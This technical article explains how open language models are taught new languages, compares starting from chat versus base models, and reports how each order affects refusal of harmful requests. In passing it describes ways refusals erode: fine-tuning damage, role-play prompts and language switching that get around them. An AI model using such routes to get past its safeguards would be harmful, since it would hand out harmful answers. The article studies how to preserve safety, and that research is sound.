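# Teaching a language model a new language: starting from a chat model or from a base model, and what each order does to safety

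## The two orders and what each leaves to the local developer

Anyone can download, run and further train an open-weight language model. Most of these models were trained mainly on English text and work poorly in most of the world's languages. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) notes that Basque ranks about fiftieth in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used for training text, with roughly a thousandth of the English share. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, answered 91 of 100 instructions correctly in English and 6 when given the same instructions in Basque.

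Developers can teach an open model a new language by training it further on text in that language. Makers often publish a model in two forms, and the developer has to choose which to start from. A base model has only learned to predict text. A chat model is a base model that its maker has also trained to follow instructions, hold a conversation and, usually, refuse harmful requests. In the chat-first order, the developer teaches the language to the chat model and hopes that it will still refuse harmful requests afterward. In the base-first order, the developer teaches the language to the base model and then does the rest of the training locally, including training it to refuse harmful requests.

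A university group that wants a general assistant in its own language might have eight GPUs and some 500 million words of news, encyclopaedia and web text. It might have almost no instructions with good answers written by native speakers, and no examples of an assistant declining a harmful request in that language. This resembles the case of Corral and colleagues, who worked with 521 million words of Basque and eight A100 GPUs.

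### How a maker turns a base model into a chat model

The maker first pretrains the model by running trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through it and adjusting its weights so that it predicts each next token better. The result is the base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

The next step is instruction tuning, in which the maker trains the model on pairs of requests and good answers. The maker typically counts only the model's errors in predicting the answers, so that the model learns to answer requests rather than write them.

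Preference tuning works on comparisons. Each training item holds a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*. Older methods train a separate reward model to score answers and then apply reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Corral and colleagues chose for its simplicity, needs no reward model. It minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

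$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

π_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer *y*, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how heavily departures from the frozen copy count. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the frozen copy.

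Safety tuning applies the same two techniques to examples in which a harmful request is paired with a refusal, or a refusal is preferred over a compliant answer. It needs many such examples. PKU-SafeRLHF, an English dataset, has about 70,000 prompts, each with two safety-labelled answers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies, concluded that most safety methods rely on large annotated datasets of this kind, which most languages lack, and that safety learned in English transfers unreliably.

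### The two recipes

Under the chat-first order the group inherits every stage above and then disturbs the result:

1. Download the maker's chat model.
2. Continue pretraining it on raw text in the new language, with some English or other familiar text mixed in to limit forgetting.
3. Repair the chat behaviour with a modest set of instructions, translated or in English.
4. Test the refusals in both languages, and add safety tuning where they have failed.

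Ballore (2026), in *LLiMba*, carried out the first three steps for Sardinian on a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba. Ballore chose a chat model because data was scarce. Raw-text training erases part of the instruction-following, but about 14,000 examples can reinforce what remains, and Ballore expected a base model to need far more examples.

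Sainz and colleagues merged steps 2 and 3 into one run and avoided outside instruction data by sampling English instructions from Llama's chat model. They gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it generated a plausible request and then an answer. Each run that used English instructions included a million of these pairs.

The base-first order has more steps, and most of them fall to the local team:

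1. Download the base model.
2. Continue pretraining it on the same mixture of raw text.
3. Instruction-tune it from nothing.
4. Preference-tune it.
5. Safety-tune it, with refusals of harmful requests and with helpful answers to harmless requests that look similar.
6. Test it in both languages.

Corral and colleagues followed this route as far as step 4. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on four passes over a mixture of 80% Basque and 20% English, then tuned it on 518,000 machine-translated instructions and 61,000 machine-translated preference pairs. The ratings behind those pairs covered instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not harmlessness. With the preference stage, correct answers rose from 23% to 30%. The team included no safety stage, and advised analysing potential harm before using the models in controlled environments.

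They also trained Llama's chat model on the preference pairs, and its correct answers in Basque fell from 6 to 2. They concluded that a team should start from a model already adapted to the language. This comparison does not test the chat-first order, because their chat model had not gone through the raw-text stage.

If a project runs out of time or money before safety tuning, a chat-first team still has whatever is left of the refusals the maker trained into the chat model, while a base-first team has a fluent assistant with no deliberate safety training. In practice, much of what people call the base-first order omits the safety stage. Sainz and colleagues ran both orders and didn't add a safety stage to either.

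A third route is to train the base model on the language, then add back the maker's alignment by adding the difference in weights between the maker's chat model and its base model. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) built assistants for Chichewa and Māori this way in *BYOL*, using Google's Gemma 3 models.

### Why raw text, and why translated instructions

Skipping the raw-text stage and training on instructions alone would save a small group most of the computing, but the Basque experiments suggest that the resulting model performs considerably worse. When Corral and colleagues trained the Llama base model directly on their translated instructions, it answered 14 of 100 test instructions correctly, compared with 23 for the model first trained on Basque text. Sainz and colleagues started from the chat model, which averaged 51.8% on 14 Basque benchmarks. Training on Basque instructions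 alone raised the average to 56.8%, while training on both instructions and raw text raised it to 63.7%.

Training a chat model on raw text alone is not enough either. Sainz and colleagues had about 1,680 Basque speakers compare answers from pairs of models, and converted the votes into chess-style ratings. The unadapted chat model rated 722, the version trained on raw Basque text rated 942, and the version trained on Basque text plus English instructions rated 1,038. On the benchmarks, adding the instructions had made little difference (62.7% against 64.2%). Training on raw text evidently weakens some of the chat behaviour, and the loss hardly shows on multiple-choice tests. A team that starts from a chat model and checks the result only on such tests could also miss damage to refusals.

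How much text is enough depends on the language. Zamir and colleagues suggest continued pretraining for languages with between 5 million and 2 billion words of usable web text, and machine translation in front of an English-speaking model for languages with less. The university group is well within that range. The evidence is less clear near the bottom of the range. Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026), in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, could collect only 13 million tokens of raw Wolof and judged them insufficient, so they relied on a mixture of 446,000 examples, most of them translated instructions or French–Wolof sentence pairs. Ballore had even less Sardinian, 11.5 million tokens, but after the raw-text stage translation still improved in every direction tested. Much of the difference is probably because Sardinian is closely related to Italian and Spanish,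 which the starting model had already learned.

Two choices at this stage matter for a small team, and one is the data mixture. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) describes continued pretraining as an established strategy and cites evidence that including English limits forgetting and helps the model learn the new language. That English is usually ordinary web text, which gives the model practice with grammar and general knowledge but contains few if any examples of an assistant refusing a request.

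The other choice is whether to update all the weights or to train low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to the model while its original weights stay frozen. *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents adapters as a way to keep raw-text training feasible on limited hardware. Adapters give lower quality than full training. In Zamir and colleagues' Chichewa tests, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 49.6% with the largest adapters and 51.8% with full training.

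Instructions are scarce because somebody has to write them. Corral and colleagues found no suitable Basque set, so they translated two English ones, one with 9,500 instructions curated by hand and one with 518,000 generated by GPT-4. The larger set gave better results (23 correct answers against 15). Translation is also cheap. In *Kakugo*, Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026) used a large model to write prompts and translate instruction sets for 54 languages, at under $50 per language, including training a small model.

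Translation quality varies more. Two native speakers checked 50 Wolof sentences from Google Translate for Lecorvé and colleagues and rated them 4.59 out of 5 for meaning and 4.78 for language. But Ballore's translated Sardinian still had Italian-influenced grammar after repeated cleaning, and in the Basque data of Sainz and colleagues, a request to translate a sentence into English became a request to translate it into Basque.

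Refusal data is harder to translate than ordinary instructions. According to Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, native speakers are expensive to recruit for such sensitive work, translated prompts lack locally specific context, and well-aligned models often refuse to translate harmful prompts. Conventional translation software does not refuse, but it can soften harmful language. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, found this when they ran 10,000 English examples through Google Translate for a Hausa safety dataset. Human editors restored the harmful intent in 3,000 of the translations but did not edit the other 7,000.

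### How to tell whether the result is safe

The safety comparison relies mainly on two rates. The unsafe rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. Some researchers call it the violation rate or attack success rate, and others report its complement, the refusal rate. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Good tests of it use requests that sound harmful, such as a question about killing weeds.

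Neither the unsafe-answer rate nor the refusal rate on harmless prompts means much alone, since a model that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests across 60 languages, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of translated harmful prompts, but it also refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. The refusal figure may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

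A model can also appear safe because its language skills are poor. The Hausa team tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 harmful requests before any Hausa training, with Google's Gemini as the grader. Gemini classed every reply as a refusal, but it also rated 96.2% of them as low-quality Hausa, and the researchers saw that the model often failed to engage with the prompt at all. This complicates any before-and-after comparison, because a model that learns the language can give harmful answers it couldn't have put into words before. Its unsafe rate can therefore rise even if training hasn't changed its tendency to refuse.

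The choice of grader also matters. Sainz and colleagues had three people grade every answer to 50 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, on subjects such as self-harm, drugs and terrorism. The graders agreed 97% of the time on the harmful prompts. But human grading is slow, so samples stay small. Every rate in the study is a multiple of 4%, which is consistent with 25 harmful and 25 harmless prompts. With 25 prompts, one answer moves a rate by four points, and an observed unsafe rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 41%.

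Grading by another model removes the limit on a test set's size, and Neuwinger and colleagues relied on this to build one with more than 200,000 prompts. But the grader also has to understand the language, and it may be weakest in the languages where nobody has checked it.

Finally, whichever order the developer chooses, the adapted model needs safety testing in both the new language and the original one, usually English. The model still answers in English, so if it no longer refuses harmful requests there, anyone can get harmful answers by switching languages. English scores cannot replace scores in the new language. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gave no unsafe answers to the 200 original English prompts but 13.7% unsafe answers when the prompts were translated, while Llama 3.3 70B Instruct's rate fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. Teams with few resources often test only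 in English, where ready-made benchmarks exist. All four safety and ethics tests for the Wolof models were in English, as were the three bias and toxicity tests for the Chichewa and Māori models.

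## Why the order of training could matter

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, and each stage of training adds a positive or negative amount to each of them. This gives a simple way to write the final weights under either order:

$$\theta_{final} = \theta_{base} + \Delta_{lang} + \Delta_{align}$$

Here θ_base is the base model's weights, Δ_lang is the change from training on the new language, and Δ_align is the change from instruction, preference and safety tuning. If each stage made the same change whatever weights it started from, the order would make no difference, because the final weights would be θ_base + Δ_lang + Δ_align either way. The resulting model could still refuse harmful requests less often than the maker's chat model, but its refusal rate would be the same under both orders.

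There are two reasons to doubt this picture, and they favour opposite orders. First, each stage of training computes its changes from the weights it starts with, and nothing automatically protects what earlier stages achieved. Later stages therefore tend to overwrite earlier ones, which favours doing the safety tuning last, as in the base-first order. Second, Δ_align differs between the orders. In the chat-first order it comes from the model's maker, who had far more data and human feedback than a local team can gather, which favours keeping it.

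### The chat vector

The third route, adding the maker's alignment back to a base model that has learned the language, takes the additive picture literally. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtracted the weights of Meta's Llama 2 base model from those of its chat model:

$$\tau = \theta_{chat} - \theta_{base}$$

They then added this chat vector, τ, to the weights θ_CP of a Llama 2 base model after continued pretraining in another language:

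$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{CP} + \tau$$

The method assumes that the change that turns the original base model into a chat model will do the same for the language-trained one, although Meta computed that change for different weights. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) describes the reverse approach, in which developers compute a language vector from two base models and add it to the chat model. The result is identical for the same three models, since θ_chat + (θ_CP − θ_base) equals θ_CP + (θ_chat − θ_base).

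### A toy example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, *w₁* and *w₂*, which both start at 0. Its refusal score is *w₁*, its language score is *w₂* − 0.5*w₁*, and both scores should be 1. Each training stage moves the weights the shortest distance that brings its own score to 1, regardless of the effect on the other score. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) describe gradient descent this way for linear models with more weights than the data can determine.

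In the chat-first order, the maker's alignment moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The language score is now −0.5, so language training has to raise it by 1.5 to reach 1. The shortest way is to lower *w₁* by 0.6 and raise *w₂* by 1.2, which cuts the refusal score from 1 to 0.4. In the base-first order, language training moves the weights to (−0.4, 0.8), and safety tuning then raises *w₁* to 1. This brings the refusal score to its target of 1 but lowers the language score from 1 to 0.3.

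| Route | *w₁* | *w₂* | Refusal score | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-first | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Base-first, local tuning as good as the maker's | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Base-first, local tuning reaches only 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Chat vector | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chat-first, then safety tuning to 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The problem arises only because both scores depend on *w₁*. If the language score were simply *w₂*, every route with full-quality alignment would end with two perfect scores. Even with the shared weight, both scores are perfect at (1, 1.5), and training on both goals at once would reach that point.

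Chat-first training leaves 0.4 of the maker's alignment, so base-first training is safer on refusals only if the local team's own tuning can reach more than 0.4. In the last row, a team that starts from the chat model and then does its own good safety tuning gets the same refusals as a base-first team and keeps more of the language.

These numbers are invented, and a real project wouldn't train each stage to a perfect fit. Forgetting also depends on how much the tasks overlap. Evron and colleagues found that when a model is trained once on each of two tasks, forgetting is worst at intermediate overlap.

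### Do the changes add up in real models?

In *OptiMer*, Song and Utiyama (2026) trained the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B on a billion tokens of Japanese, and separately on the same amount of Chinese, maths and code. They then compared the resulting weight changes with the one Google had made by instruction tuning, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. The similarity between the continued-pretraining changes and the instruction-tuning change was about 0.03, compared with roughly 0.3 between the various continued-pretraining changes.

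When Song and Utiyama searched for the combination that scored best on Japanese tasks, they found one that used 0.57 of the instruction change and 0.06 of the Japanese change, alongside changes for other subjects. Plain addition would use all of both, so this weakens the apparent support for the additive model. Song and Utiyama also didn't test refusals.

Right angles are weaker protection than they sound. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from the idea that safe behaviour depends on a small set of sensitive directions in the space of weights. Let *g* be the gradient of the new task's loss at the aligned model. After training for a short time *t*, the weights have moved by approximately

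$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

The first term is the initial direction of movement, which may avoid the sensitive directions almost entirely. The second term appears because the gradient turns as the weights move, and this term can point directly into the sensitive directions. Movement in those directions then grows with *t*². The damage grows with the square of that movement, or *t*⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by sixteen.

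This result holds only early in training, while the weights are still close to those of the aligned model, and only if the gradient does turn that way. Continued pretraining on hundreds of millions of words probably moves the weights much further. Springer and colleagues used two small chat models and seven fine-tuning datasets, none of which was raw text in a new language. When they trained all the weights, a score for overlap with the sensitive directions broadly separated dangerous datasets from harmless ones, but it did not when they trained low-rank adapters.

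Weight changes also seem to add together less cleanly as they move a model farther from its starting weights. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) reports that, in a model that matches images with text, they combine cleanly only in a small region around those weights. A developer's post-training and a long run of language training may both move the weights outside that region.

### The case for putting safety last

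*Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that a model gradually forgets its first stage of post-training during the second. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested this with preference tuning on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained adapters for harmlessness and then helpfulness, and also in the reverse order. For each goal, they measured a margin, which is how much more strongly the tuned model favoured the preferred answers than the original model had. Training for helpfulness second cut the harmlessness margin by 23.6%, and training for harmlessness second cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%. This forgetting occurred even though the second stage's updates stayed nearly at right angles to the first goal, with a cosine close to zero.

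Raw text may be a particularly bad kind of data to train on after alignment. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that when an aligned model is perturbed, it tends to keep what it learned from its huge pretraining dataset and lose what it learned from the much smaller alignment dataset. Continued pretraining uses the same kind of text and the same objective as pretraining, so it could move a chat model back toward its base model. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that the training examples with the largest gradients damage alignment most and push models toward their pretrained behaviour. Text in a language the model barely knows probably contains many such examples.

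Later training can also harm a model built in the base-first order. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) points out that safety updates can disturb weights that general abilities depend on, and in this order the new language is one of those abilities. The protection for refusals also lasts only while safety tuning is the final stage. If a ministry or company fine-tunes the finished model on its own documents, that training can weaken the refusals the local team put in. Adding safety material to the raw-text stage as well is a partial remedy. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that fine-tuning quickly erased a safety habit that a model had learned only in post-training, while a habit learned in both pretraining and post-training held up better.

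### The case for keeping the maker's alignment

Huang and colleagues explain why a local team would struggle to repeat the maker's work. The team would have to decide what good behaviour is, collect human judgements, train a reward model that doesn't overfit, and run unstable reinforcement learning with several models in memory at once. Direct preference optimization is simpler but still needs preference data in the target language.

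The strength of the original training may also affect how much of it survives. When Bhandari and colleagues repeated their experiment with PKU-SafeRLHF, whose safety labels give a much stronger signal, later training for helpfulness raised the harmlessness margin from 14.1 to 16.9. If a chat model's safety training is similarly strong, the model might keep most of its refusals after language training. However, both stages of that experiment used preference pairs from the same English dataset, which is a much smaller change than training on a billion tokens of Basque or Japanese.

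Safety training in English transfers unreliably to other languages. A chat model can therefore keep all of its original safety training while learning Hausa and still respond unsafely to a request in Hausa. In that case, even a few safety examples written by local speakers might work better than the original training.

### How models store refusals

Two studies from the second half of 2026 are relevant to how much of a chat model's built-in safety a team can expect to keep when teaching it a new language. Neither study trained a model on a new language or compared the two orders.

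In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that standard refusals are a narrow habit with little connection to the rest of what a model has learned. They gave 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions to two chat models and looked at the first five words of each answer. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of answers to harmless instructions and more than 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

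They then compared ways of teaching base models to refuse. A model learned a fixed refusal in roughly 100 steps, about as quickly as it learned an arbitrary unrelated sentence. The fixed refusal also seemed about as unfamiliar to the model as the arbitrary sentence. On a batch of four harmful prompts, the gradient's size was 58.6 for the fixed refusal and 54.4 for the arbitrary sentence, compared with 7.3 for a natural response that discussed the particular request.

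A model also easily loses what it learns this way. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on either fixed or natural refusals, and then on grade-school maths problems. After the maths training, the share of 520 harmful English requests that it refused fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% with natural ones. But natural refusals did not always last longer. With Qwen2.5 7B, further training on 10,000 harmless instructions raised the unsafe rate by 26 points after fixed refusals and by 30 points after natural ones, although the natural version remained safer overall.

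If Zhang and colleagues are right, starting from a chat model is risky because the maker's refusals are the part of the model most vulnerable to later training. Starting from a base model is less risky as long as safety tuning comes last. But a local team would build the same weakness into its own model if it translated one stock apology and trained on it thousands of times.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, asked which weights make a model refuse. In each of two pairs of models with the same architecture, they copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into one without safety training. They tested the hybrids on harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. In the pair they studied most closely, the hybrid refused 61 of 100 prompts when they copied all the feed-forward weights, which process each token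 separately, and 8 when they copied all the attention weights, which move information between tokens. The feed-forward hybrid also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts. Feed-forward layers hold several times as many weights as attention layers in these models, so part of the gap may reflect how many weights the researchers copied.

They next divided the feed-forward layers into blocks of four and added blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, which covered both pairs and three sets of 30 prompts. The concentration is mild, though. In the 100-prompt test, that block alone gave 13 refusals and layers 20–23 gave 11. In five of the six searches, adding another safety-trained block sometimes reduced refusals, which is a reason for caution when adding a whole chat vector.

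The location of refusals matters because language training may change some layers more than others. According to *Continually Adding New Languages*, the earliest layers encode the input in its own language, the middle layers reason in something close to English, and the last layers turn the result into the target language. If refusals sit mainly in the middle layers, a team starting from a chat model might preserve them by freezing those layers. But layers 8–11 of a 28- or 32-layer model are close to the border between early and middle. *Specializing Without Forgetting* (2026) also found that resetting groups of layers affected translation differently depending on the language family and the direction of translation.

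The evidence about the late layers also conflicts. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupts late feed-forward layers that turn this representation into a refusal. Those layers are among the ones that have to change for a model to write in a new language. If so, chat-first training would damage refusals but leave the representation, which is the harder part, intact, and a small amount of safety tuning might be enough to restore the refusals.

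### What each account predicts

These accounts lead to different expectations about experiments:

- **Independent changes that add up.** With alignment of equal quality, both orders give similar unsafe rates, and adding the chat vector to a language-trained base model works about as well as either.
- **Later training overwrites earlier training.** A chat model loses refusals as language training goes on, in English as well as in the new language. A base-first model with a real safety stage at the end is safer than a chat-first model without one.
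- **The maker's alignment is better than anything local.** Chat-first models stay safer even after some loss, and the gap is widest where local safety data is scarcest.
- **Refusals are a narrow habit.** Even a short run of harmless text does serious damage, while general helpfulness holds up much better.
- **Refusals depend on particular layers.** Protecting the right layers during language training preserves them at little cost to the language. If only the late layers break, the same small safety dataset should also achieve more on a damaged chat model than on a base model that never had safety training.

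## Experiments that ran both orders

Three research teams have adapted both a Llama chat model and its base model to a new language and compared how the resulting models handle harmful requests. One team worked on Traditional Chinese and two on Basque. All three found that the model built from the chat model was safer. But none of them gave the model built from the base model any deliberate safety tuning. The experiments therefore compare the alignment a chat model keeps after adaptation with ordinary instruction tuning, not with competent safety tuning in the new language.

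### Traditional Chinese, Llama 2

Huang and colleagues, who introduced the chat vector in 2023, ran the largest of the three safety tests. They trained the 13-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens each of Traditional Chinese, from sources such as news, Wikipedia, government reports and academic abstracts. They then fine-tuned both models on the same set of about 80,000 Chinese prompts with answers by GPT-4, plus some translation and summarisation examples. They mention no safety examples, although GPT-4 may have declined some of the prompts.

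The test used 200 randomly chosen prompts from each of seven categories of a Chinese safety benchmark, and GPT-3.5 labelled every answer safe or unsafe.

| Category | Chat-first, unsafe | Base-first, unsafe | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 13.0% | 66.0% | 53.0 |
| Unfairness and discrimination | 11.5% | 24.0% | 12.5 |
| Crime and illegal activities | 14.5% | 37.5% | 23.0 |
| Physical harm | 2.5% | 1.5% | −1.0 |
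| Mental health | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| Privacy and property | 11.0% | 15.5% | 4.5 |
| Ethics and morality | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.5 |
| **Average** | **7.9%** | **21.4%** | **13.5** |

Since the categories are equally large, each model's average is also its share of unsafe answers across all 1,400 prompts. The chat-first model gave 110 unsafe answers and the base-first model gave 299, a difference far too large to come from the choice of prompts. Insults account for more than half of that difference, and without them the averages are 7.0% for the chat-first model and 13.9% for the base-first model. Crime and discrimination also show clear gaps. In the other four categories the differences are small enough to be chance, and in physical harm the base-first model did slightly better, with three unsafe answers against five.

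The low rates in some categories may reflect the prompts more than the models. According to the instructions given to GPT-3.5, only some of the prompts contain unsafe content, so a model can answer many of them helpfully without doing anything wrong.

Both models trained on the same Chinese text and the same instructions, so the gap should come from the starting model, apart from normal variation between identical training runs. The chat-first model was safer even though its Chinese was about as good as the other model's. Both answered 99.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese, and GPT-4 scored them similarly on 80 everyday questions, giving the chat-first model 6.46 out of 10 and the other 6.13. Some of Llama 2's original alignment evidently survived billions of tokens of raw text and a round of fine-tuning.

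Huang and colleagues report no result for the original chat model on these prompts, so it is unknown how much safety the chat-first model lost while learning the new language. Their sample answers show that it lost some. Asked how to obtain drugs, it listed pharmacies, the black market and the internet. Asked to teach the user to swear, it politely declined, while the base-first model asked which swear words the user had in mind. On 1,000 further prompts that used role play to get around a model's refusals, the chat-first model gave unsafe answers to 31.3% and the base-first model to 46.6%, both high rates.

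Another of their tests separates the raw-text stage from the fine-tuning. They had the models continue roughly 2,200 unfinished passages of web text, about half chosen because they were likely to provoke toxic continuations. They scored the results with Perspective API, a tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Average toxicity of continuations | Started from chat model | Started from base model |
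|---|---|---|
| In Chinese, after raw text only | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| In Chinese, after raw text and instructions | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| In English, after raw text only | 0.11 | 0.32 |

The English row shows that after 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese, the former chat model was still much less toxic in English than the former base model, so training on raw text had not fully returned it to its base model's behavior. In the Chinese rows, ordinary instruction tuning closed most of the gap in toxicity but did not close the gap on harmful requests. The reason may be that 80,000 helpful answers teach a model to write politely but give it little practice in deciding when to decline.

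Nobody checked GPT-3.5's labels by hand. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure false refusals, so part of the chat-first model's advantage could come from a general tendency to refuse.

In the same paper, Huang and colleagues tested Chinese-Alpaca, a 13-billion-parameter assistant that other developers had built in the base-first order, by training a Llama base model on Chinese text and then on instructions. On the same kind of prompts, its unsafe rates were 5.0% for insults, 3.0% for crime, 2.0% for discrimination and at most 1.0% in every other category. The average is about 1.7%, well below the 7.9% of their own chat-first model, which complicates any simple reading of the paper's results. Chinese-Alpaca also scored higher on the everyday questions, with 7.58 out of 10.

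Two base-first models therefore differed by almost 20 points, while the two orders differed by 13.5. The content and quality of the instruction data could easily matter more than the starting model, so a team with good data may not need to start from a chat model. But the comparison isn't controlled, because Chinese-Alpaca was trained on its own Chinese text and instructions and had an enlarged vocabulary, and any of these could have contributed. A version of Chinese-Alpaca built from a chat model might also have been safer still, but none exists.

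### Basque, with the same data on both starting points

Sainz and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison, using a more recent model. They trained the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same mixture of 3.5 billion tokens of Basque text and 350 million tokens from their million sampled English instructions. Both versions went through the mixture four times with the same settings. The team expected the models built on the chat version to keep its safety behaviour.

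To check, the researchers used their 50 prompts in Basque and in English translation. The counts in brackets are based on the assumption that 25 of the prompts were harmful.

| Model | Unsafe, Basque | Unsafe, English |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, chat-first | 24% (6) | 16% (4) |
| 8B, base-first | 44% (11) | 20% (5) |
| 8B, untouched chat model | 8% (2) | 4% (1) |
| 70B, chat-first | 4% (1) | 4% (1) |
| 70B, untouched chat model | 20% (5) | 8% (2) |

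The 20-point gap in Basque is a difference of only five answers. If the two models were equally safe, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 23% of the time by Fisher's exact test. The results are compatible with anything from a 6-point advantage for the base-first order to a 43-point advantage for the chat-first order.

That calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, but they aren't quite, because both models received the same prompts. A paired test could be more sensitive, but it needs the results for each prompt. The evidence for the chat-first order would be strongest if the base-first model also failed on all six prompts where the chat-first model failed. Only the base-first model would then have failed on the other five. If the order made no difference, all five would go in the same direction with a probability of one in sixteen, which just misses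 the usual standard of one in twenty. With around 90 harmful prompts, the team would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

In English the models differed by a single answer, which is no evidence of a difference at all.

The evidence that language training damaged the chat model is also weak. Its unsafe answers rose from two to six in Basque and from one to four in English, but neither change is statistically significant. The English change is more worrying because better language skills can't explain it. Sainz and colleagues conclude that much of the chat model's alignment carried over. The four unsafe English answers could also be a sign of damage, and the sample is too small to tell which interpretation is right.

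False refusals don't explain the gap between the orders. The chat-first model refused none of the harmless prompts in either language, and the base-first model refused one, in English.

BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, gives firmer numbers for the same models because it is much larger. Its questions are designed to elicit stereotyped answers. In Basque, the chat-first model answered 70.8% correctly and the base-first model 51.7%. In English, they scored 87.1% and 72.4%. The original chat model scored 71.0% in Basque and 87.7% in English, so the language training barely lowered its scores. This supports the idea that the effects of a developer's post-training can survive extensive training on Basque text. However, choosing the right option from a list is a different skill from refusing a request, and BBQ partly measures reading comprehension, at which the chat model was better before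 the language training.

The base model in the safety test learned Basque and instruction-following at the same time, which limits what we can conclude from the comparison about the order of training. Sainz and colleagues also built models in the stricter base-first sequence, with Basque first and instructions afterward. These models performed about as well on benchmarks and with human judges, but the researchers didn't run the safety test on them.

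The instructions also affect the comparison, because they came from Llama's chat model. The base-first model was learning to imitate an aligned model, possibly including some of its refusals. The chat-first model was training on examples of its own behaviour, which made up about one token in eleven throughout training. Both models were probably safer than they would have been with instructions from elsewhere, and a team that trains a chat model on raw text alone probably won't do as well.

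After Basque training, the 70-billion-parameter chat-first model gave one unsafe answer in each language, down from five in Basque and two in English before it. These counts are again too low to establish an improvement, but they give some reason to doubt that chat-first training always harms safety. The model's size may help, though its training was also gentler in one respect. The team doubled the batch size but kept the same learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights), so the 70B model took about half as many steps through the text. There was no 70B base-first model, so the two orders can't be compared at that size.

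Basque speakers who used the models also slightly preferred the chat-first ones. In their vote, the chat-first model from the safety test rated 1,038 and its base-first counterpart 1,017, with overlapping margins of error. A 21-point difference means people would choose the chat-first answer only slightly more than half the time. The chat-first model rated higher with every mixture of Basque text and instructions that the team tried, and with Basque instructions alone the gap grew to 65 points. Corral and colleagues cite earlier work that found the opposite, that a base model learns a new language better, but the Basque speakers noticed no loss of quality from starting with the chat model.

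### Basque, with uneven training

*DIPLomA* (Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi, 2025) reports the largest gap between the two starting points. The paper is mainly about the chat-vector route, but the team also built two conventional models for comparison. Both received the same instruction tuning, on 261,000 instructions that the team had machine-translated into Basque, mixed with English ones in a ratio of four to one. The original English instructions came from Llama 3 models, by the same sampling method that Sainz and colleagues used.

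One of the two models started as the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The other started as Llama-eus, the Llama 3.1 8B base model that Corral and colleagues had already trained on Basque text. A native speaker translated 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard English set, into Basque. Human graders judged the Basque answers, and GPT-4o judged the English ones.

| Share of 100 answers | Tuned chat model | Tuned Llama-eus | Untouched chat model |
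|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Basque | 23% | 5% | 7% |
| Safe, English | 90% | 15% | 94% |
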